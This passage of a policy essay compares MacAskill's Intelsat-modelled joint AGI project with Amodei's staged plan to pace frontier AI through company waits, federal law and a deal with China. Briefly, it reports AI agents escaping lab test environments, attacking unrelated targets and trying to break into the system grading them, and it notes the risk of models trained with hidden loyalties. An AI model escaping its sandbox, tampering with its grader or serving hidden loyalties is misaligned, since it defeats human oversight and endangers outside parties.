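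A monopoly would let the developer slow down at the most dangerous stage, when even a pause of a few months could be valuable. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains the worry about dictatorship. The board of the first AGI project would decide which instructions and values its AI followed. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, whoever controlled the board might dominate every other government. If several governments shared that control, the others could resist one that turned authoritarian.

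### How Intelsat worked

MacAskill models the joint project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. A satellite network was one of the ideas he accepted, because the United States already led in that technology.

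Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States built the Intelsat network with partners when it could have built it alone. The US government wanted a propaganda victory and influence in developing countries, and imposing an American system would have undermined both. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which planned a network of medium-altitude satellites. These satellites move across the sky, so they need expensive ground stations, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so it works with simpler stations.

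In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up the network with other countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

The countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964. It gave each member votes in proportion to its investment (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The United States had 61 votes out of 100, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Comsat cast the American votes and managed the network.

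The agreement limited later members to a combined 17% of the votes, which kept the American share above 50%. Most matters needed only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen important matters needed the largest member's votes plus 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European support. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 for certain budgets, contracts and launches, which those three countries could supply without Europe.

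Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States benefited disproportionately. By 1972 Americans had supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat was spending 92% of its money in the United States.

The United States had secured its early control by promising to renegotiate. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped any member's share of the board's votes at 40%. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the weighted votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors. The United States and two allies could therefore no longer block a decision that all the other governors supported. Each country had one vote in a separate assembly. Comsat stopped managing the network in 1979.

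Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Regional systems and fibre-optic cables then took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Who would join, and on what terms

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization.

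MacAskill admits that this membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but he considers it the most that Washington might accept. He and Hadshar also argue that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join, the figure was still 31%.

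Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations. They would also have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. So a company could still train a very large model for a field such as medicine. This exception may be as hard to police as MAIM's red line on automated AI research.

The project would hire one or more existing labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year, so this would put the project roughly 8 to 17 months ahead of the trend. MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result, but he thinks the ability to stop and start development would be worth it.

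Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. Countries in good standing would receive part of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut the remaining non-members out of all AI-related trade.

The whole arrangement would be temporary, as Intelsat's was. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

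### A worked vote

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, including large companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no vote.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include choosing the lab, setting limits on the AI's values, and deciding when to deploy a model or release its weights.

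Suppose that the eight smaller founders hold 1.875% each, that countries buy all the equity for sale, and that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes (the draft is unclear on this last point).

| Votes in favour | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and five founders | 61.4% | 6 | Passes | Fails |
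| Those six, plus later members with 6% | 67.4% | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and every non-founder | 85% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States could block anything. Any four other founders could block a major decision, although they would hold only 7.5% of the votes.

If companies bought the 23%, however, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of those votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the equity for sale. In either case, the requirement for six founders would be the only thing stopping the United States from making major decisions alone.

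That requirement appears in MacAskill's main proposal but not in his draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the draft, Washington might choose the lab and set the first limits on the AI's values without any ally's support. Adding the requirement to the treaty would fix this.

### From rivals to shareholders

Governments usually restrain a rival's project from outside, by spying on it or threatening it. MacAskill's design would bring some of them into the project and give them votes, so the checks and balances would be institutional. A Dutch government that distrusted an American plan could vote against it and try to persuade three other founders to do the same.

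A country might ignore the project's votes, so the plan adds two physical safeguards. Half the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the computers down. The project would also encrypt its models' weights so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them.

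MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing for this. In a simple version with three countries, the secret is 7 and the project draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. It gives each country one point on the line: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two countries can redraw the line and find the secret where it crosses the vertical axis. One country alone learns nothing useful, because lines through its point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six countries out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Any six founders could then unlock the weights, including six allies acting without the United States.

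Under this design, labs would also not need to coordinate with one another, because national law would stop them from training frontier models outside the project. They would not have to agree on a perplexity limit or ask for an antitrust exemption. But if the project hired only one lab, the others would lose their most important business, and the plan offers them little compensation.

| | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to a violator | What it leans on |
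|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelsat, 1964** | Member states and their telecoms bodies | A committee with weighted votes | Suspension for not paying | American satellites and rockets |
| **Joint project** | Member states, and labs through national law | The board and the founding governments | Founders withhold keys or shut down computers | American consent; allies' role in making chips |
| **Outsiders in good standing** | States that accept the training limit | Undecided | Exclusion from AI-related trade | A way to verify that they are not building AGI |

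### Would the United States join?

MacAskill thinks the United States might join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if spending keeps growing. Allies could also apply pressure. For example, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or several countries could start a rival project. He compares such a project to Airbus, which European countries founded partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners.

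He concedes that such threats are far outside what governments would consider today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all influence. The threats might not need to be very credible either, because the United States would give up so little.

Each concession that makes the plan more attractive to Washington also weakens the plan's restraint on the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project in which the United States would "call the shots day to day" while other countries influenced a small number of decisions.

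Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a leading country will sometimes share a strategic technology without being forced to. But Intelsat's satellites were mainly commercial, and America's armed forces had their own systems. AGI would have much greater military value. The United States also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory, whereas it could use AGI without their permission. But the United States depends on foreign chipmaking, which gives allies more leverage than they had in 1964, at least until it has enough chips.

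### China inside or outside

MacAskill assumes that the United States would reject China as a founder, but China could join later. Even if China bought all the equity for sale, it could not block a major decision. Membership would give China the right to buy frontier chips, which the United States has spent years trying to keep from it.

China could instead stay outside in good standing, but it would have to stop training frontier models while the United States and its allies built superintelligence. The promise to respect its sovereignty would be hard to trust, since China would have little power to enforce it afterwards. If China refused, the project would have no monopoly. Larger training runs might widen the American lead, now only months, but China could respond by combining its own labs.

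Intelsat's history suggests how countries excluded from a joint AGI project, or given a subordinate role in it, may react. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, President Johnson's national security adviser, Rostow (1967), told American agencies that they could deny technology and launches to satellites that would undercut the single global system. France and West Germany then struggled to get an American launch for their satellite, Symphonie. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, traces Europe's decision to build its own launcher to the conditions Washington set. Europe also had other motives, including jobs and technological independence. Ariane went on to win most of the commercial launch market.

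### One project or several

Part of the case against a single project comes from MacAskill's colleagues at Forethought. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that centralising Western AGI development is probably harmful on balance, though they are very unsure.

They accept that a single project would reduce racing between Western labs. However, regulation could also reduce it somewhat, and competing labs have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. A single project could either reduce or intensify racing with China. A larger American lead would leave more time to pause, but centralising might provoke China to speed up or even blockade Taiwan.

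The effect on security is also unclear. Suppose that three labs each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 27%, so a single project would be safer if its own risk were below that. Government protection might achieve this, but spies would try harder to steal from a single project because it would be a more valuable target.

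Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. When several labs compete, outsiders can buy advanced AI from different sellers, and rival experts can expose wrongdoing. In a single project, a few people might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice. Hadshar and Davidson also ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough. Some of their remedies, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, would help. But the project could withdraw that permission, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep selling to survive.

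MacAskill's plan addresses part of this objection, because several governments would be watching the project and it could hire more than one lab. The plan also looks better than a project run by the American government alone, which he considers one of the main alternatives. When he compares it with well-regulated private labs, his main doubts include that the joint project might concentrate power and lead to slow, poor decisions.

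He has also become less convinced that an international project is desirable. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he gives more weight than before to the possibilities that AI improving its own software will speed up progress less dramatically than he feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe. The acceleration in pretraining during 2026 is some evidence against the first possibility, and the escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments that summer are evidence against the second.

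### Can votes restrain the host?

The hardest case for the design is an American government that loses a vote and seizes the project's computers on its territory, which would give it half the project's computing power. If its allies shut down only the other half, a training run that would have taken three months would take six. To stop the United States, the allies would need switches that work inside American data centres, where American engineers could look for ways to disconnect them.

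MacAskill acknowledges that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this". In his milder alternative, each founder would own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. A defector would then have fewer chips to use, but the United States could continue with those it owned.

Dividing the key has a similar weakness. It protects the weights in storage, but computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it. Whoever controls the machines might be able to copy it then, unless the hardware prevented this. The project's researchers would also remember how they trained it.

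As another safeguard, under the draft treaty the AI's design should prevent loyalty to any one country or person. The allies could be protected even after a seizure if the AI refused to help. But nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a model has no hidden loyalties, and whoever held the weights could try to retrain it.

Votes would restrain the United States most in the early years, while it needed its allies' chips, money and researchers. The promise to renegotiate later is weaker than it was for Intelsat. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Europe could expect more bargaining power at the next negotiation. Hadshar and MacAskill recognise that an American lead in AGI might instead grow, which would give the United States less reason to share control.

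Delay would also favour the United States. Intelsat's members hoped to have permanent arrangements in force by January 1970 but took until February 1973, and the interim rules applied until then. MacAskill's draft sets a deadline but does not specify what happens if the members miss it. Three extra years under interim rules mattered little for satellites, but a similar delay after AGI might give the United States, as host, enough time to stop needing anyone else's agreement.

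## Amodei's staged plan: company commitments, national law, then agreement with China

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his plan in two essays, on 12 September and 30 November 2026. He would leave frontier AI with competing companies, whereas MacAskill's joint project would put it under a single organisation. The plan would add restraints in stages, beginning with promises a company can make alone and ending with an agreement with China. Amodei's plan combines company protocols, law and great-power balance more explicitly than any other proposal.

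### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he had changed his mind by September. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He thought more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

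He was also under pressure from his own staff. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before the first essay and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that Smith (2026) reproduces in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from current models. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability.

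Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also opposes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. According to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he told CBS that a ban would mean giving up medical breakthroughs.

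### Promises by one company, then by several

A company can carry out the first stage without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

Anthropic's 14-day wait should slow AI progress more than its six-week delay to pretraining. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait while AI research accelerated, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week delay to pretraining would add only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland thinks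 the model slightly underestimates this effect.

In the second stage, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei told CBS that the agreement might cover how often labs release models, but that the government has to take part. The labs would also need an antitrust waiver or a law to make such an agreement.

The interviewer asked whether the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to food inspectors, could keep up with such a fast-changing technology. According to 龙, he answered that the evaluators could tell the labs what pace evaluators can keep up with, which could help set the speed limit. This is a sensible way to choose the limit, provided the evaluators can safely tell the companies that give them access to slow down.

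### A federal law

The November essay is mostly about the next stage, an American law that would bind every frontier lab. Amodei wants it to do five things:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access an employee has.
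4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The government would pace the frontier more generally. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability before safety and security have improved to match.

The government could block both commercial releases and internal training or use. The power to block internal training or use would close the EU AI Act's gap for models still in development.

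The most original part of the plan is its speed limit. Labs already use AI for routine research work, such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei sees no sharp boundary between this and full recursive self-improvement. He therefore proposes a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If a lab finished such a model on 1 March and had to wait 90 days, it would have to keep using older models for this research until 30 May.

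Companies could get around the rule in at least two ways. A lab could improve its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Or, if a lab sold its new model during the wait, a competitor could use it for research unless the law also covered the use of other companies' models.

Lifland estimates that a 60–90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are uncertain medians, based on the generous assumptions that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Even so, the delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The remaining time would have to come from a longer wait or the fifth principle.

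For the fifth principle, Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that labs can use for AI research. An agency could measure whether labs comply with a cap, but it would have to judge whether safety has improved enough. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report suggests how contested those judgements would be. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to keep them from being arbitrary or secret. Lifland still supports the blocking power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

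Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it follows the federal rules. Companies that ask for a federal law often want it to replace state laws and limit lawsuits, so these positions make the plan look less like an industry's attempt to protect itself.

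### A six-month lead and a 90-day wait

An American law would not bind Chinese labs. Suppose that an American lab is 180 days ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and that each of its new models has to wait 90 days. If research stopped completely during the wait, each model would cost the lab 90 days. In practice its staff would carry on with older models. If a wait lasts *w* days and research continues at a fraction *r* of the speed the new model would allow, the time lost is

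*w*(1 − *r*).

At half speed, a 90-day wait sets a lab back 45 days. The table shows the American lead in days; a negative number means the Chinese lab is ahead.

| Models that have waited | Only the American lab waits, and research stops | Only the American lab waits, at half speed | Both labs wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 1 | 90 | 135 | 180 |
| 2 | 0 | 90 | 180 |
| 4 | −180 | 0 | 180 |

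If everyone waits equally long, the lead stays the same and everyone gains time for safety work. Four such waits would add 180 days if research continued at half speed, or 360 days if it stopped.

However, the leader has to wait first. The American lab would finish its 90-day wait when the Chinese lab was still 90 days from building a comparable model. Washington would therefore learn whether China reciprocated only after American labs had slowed down. With a six-month lead, it could test China's good faith once, stop waiting if China cheated, and still be ahead. With a three-month lead, which is Raschka's estimate of the gap between the best public models, one wait would use up half the lead or all of it.

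Lifland's estimates are similar. A two-month delay would reduce a six-month lead to four months by the time AI research was fully automated. A delay of three and a half to five months would reduce it to one to two and a half months by the later milestone, and would eliminate a three-month lead. These estimates assume that Chinese labs do not slow down when American labs do.

If researchers need a year and America is six months ahead, American labs cannot take the year alone without falling six months behind. Lifland reads the second essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small, and disagrees because he thinks safety will take many years. But even a slowdown of the shorter length Amodei estimates seems to require Chinese cooperation.

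### From democracies to China

Amodei proposes that democratic governments coordinate with each other before or while they approach authoritarian ones. Nearly all the frontier labs in democracies are American, so US allies would contribute mainly through their control over parts of the chip supply, such as ASML's lithography machines. They could also apply the same waiting period, to stop labs from avoiding it by moving their research abroad.

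The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that democracies alone are too narrow a group to govern dangers that affect everyone. It proposes giving a wider body, with the United Nations working alongside regional organisations and independent assessors, the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. Countries would have more reason to accept rules they had helped to write. But a UN body would need American and Chinese consent, and the United States has already objected even to a UN panel with no power over anyone.

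Amodei distinguishes three levels of agreement with authoritarian governments. The easiest is a ban on narrow, dangerous uses of AI. For example, the United States and China might promise not to use it to develop biological weapons. Neither would give up much, and both would be safer if terrorists also found it harder to get AI help with these weapons.

Testing before release is harder, because it could delay a valuable product. Some cheating would be detectable, since anyone can test a Chinese model once its developer publishes the weights, but outsiders couldn't check a lab's best model if the lab never released it.

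A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the hardest of these measures. It would restrict the activity most likely to decide the race, and violations would be hard to detect because they would consist of researchers using one model instead of another inside their own building.

These levels differ in the gain from cheating, *g*, and the chance of getting caught, *p*. Cheating is not worthwhile if *pL* exceeds *g*, where *L* is the penalty. The gains below are invented, and *L* is set at 5.

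| Level of agreement | Gain from cheating | Detection needed | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow uses | 0.5 | More than 10% | Intelligence agencies |
| Testing before release | 2 | More than 40% | Anyone who tests the released model |
| Speed limit | 6 | Even certainty is not enough | Evaluators or inspectors inside the lab |

Success at the first level would therefore be weak evidence that the third is achievable, but it would give the two governments practice. The incident channel they agreed on in September, which Amodei applauds, is a start. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

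### What a slower race gives up

Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. This is clearly false if one side alone slows down by more than its lead. If both slow down, whether he is right depends on what makes a lead valuable.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and models improve by 10 points a month on some measure of capability. The leader is then 60 points ahead. If both sides slow to 4 points a month and the leader stays six months ahead, its lead is only 24 points.

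That smaller gap would matter little if armies and companies take years to put a new model to use. Mazarr expects a gradual, uneven transition, which supports Amodei's claim. The gap would matter a lot to someone who wanted the United States to become so powerful that China could not respond. But such a lead might also tempt China to sabotage American data centres, so giving some of it up could make the United States safer. Amodei's claim therefore seems right for a matched slowdown, unless the goal is dominance.

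### Who is proposing the rules

Many critics object more to Amodei than to his plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

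Chinese commentators have made much the same complaint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic asked the major labs to slow down or pause in June, days after it had reportedly filed for the share sale at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* compares frontier AI to a martial arts manual in a famous Chinese novel, where the master who wins the manual locks it away and forbids his students to use it. The commentary accepts that the dangers of AI are real, but says that Amodei cannot be a neutral arbiter while his company makes its money from frontier AI.

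Anthropic's interest in the rules is a good reason not to let it write them, but does not make them bad. If a waiting period applied only to models that go beyond the existing frontier, it would constrain a leading lab first, and a smaller lab could catch up while the leader waited. If it applied to any model much better than a lab's own last one, every lab would wait and Anthropic would keep its lead. Congress should therefore define carefully which models must wait.

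Karpf's more practical objection is to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to banking supervisors, because the government can penalise a bank that ignores its supervisors. This was a fair criticism of the September plan. Amodei's November proposal would largely answer it by letting the government block a lab's model, but only if Congress enacts the proposal.

| | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to a violator | What it leans on |
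|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company commitments** | Anthropic, by choice | Embedded evaluators | Criticism | Anthropic's goodwill |
| **Common standards** | Labs in democracies that agree | Evaluators, with officials involved | Undecided | An antitrust waiver |
| **Federal law** | Frontier labs under American law | Agencies, licensed testers and evaluators | The government blocks a release or training run | Congress, the president and a lead over China |
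| **Agreement with China** | Both governments | Undecided | Undecided | Reliable verification; national law in both countries |

### Chip controls and cooperation

Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to check the location of exported chips.

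Export controls could complement an agreement with China. They slow China down, which lets American labs wait longer without losing their lead, and they limit how fast China could race if the agreement collapsed. The location checks could also help inspectors verify a later treaty.

China's leaders, though, may see the offer as a request to stay in second place. If both countries waited equally long, the United States would keep its lead, and China would get no chips in return. China would gain a lower risk of catastrophe, but its leaders would value that highly only if they believed in the danger. Smith therefore argues that someone needs to make China "properly scared".

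Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. If China responded by racing harder or threatening data centres, tighter controls could undermine the agreement they are meant to make possible.

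Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's reply to worries about China as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This reply supports a short wait, but it does not explain why China would accept the third level of agreement. Washington could improve the offer by keeping the controls during negotiations but saying which verified steps would lead it to relax them.

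Lifland would instead have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. The pause would be a stronger signal than a 14-day wait, but a three-month lead leaves little time for talks. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project are open to Amodei's order, and their *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

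### What the new Congress might do

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely, partly because pro-safety campaign groups did well in the elections and the industry's did poorly.

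President Trump, who has rejected calls for regulation, is the main obstacle to a national law. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of the votes in each house, which is 290 in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Many Republicans would have to vote for the override.

Trump might accept a narrower law, since the White House was already considering making its accord with the labs binding. A bill that required audits, evaluators and incident reports would cover much of Amodei's first three principles. Trump would find the waiting period harder to accept, since its purpose is to slow American labs. IFP combines its safety recommendations with a call for Congress to ensure companies can build data centres in America, and a bill that did both might win some Republican votes.

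Another problem is that legislation is slow. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Lifland's estimates assume a wait that begins in the same month as the new Congress, before it could pass any bill. If the law took effect a year later, labs might already have used several new models to build their successors.

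Congressional committees can act sooner, because hearings and subpoenas do not need the president's signature. They could demand the labs' records of how soon researchers start using each new model and how much faster it makes their work. Those records would help Congress judge whether 60 days is long enough, and would show the labs' competitors whether Anthropic is keeping to its 14 days.
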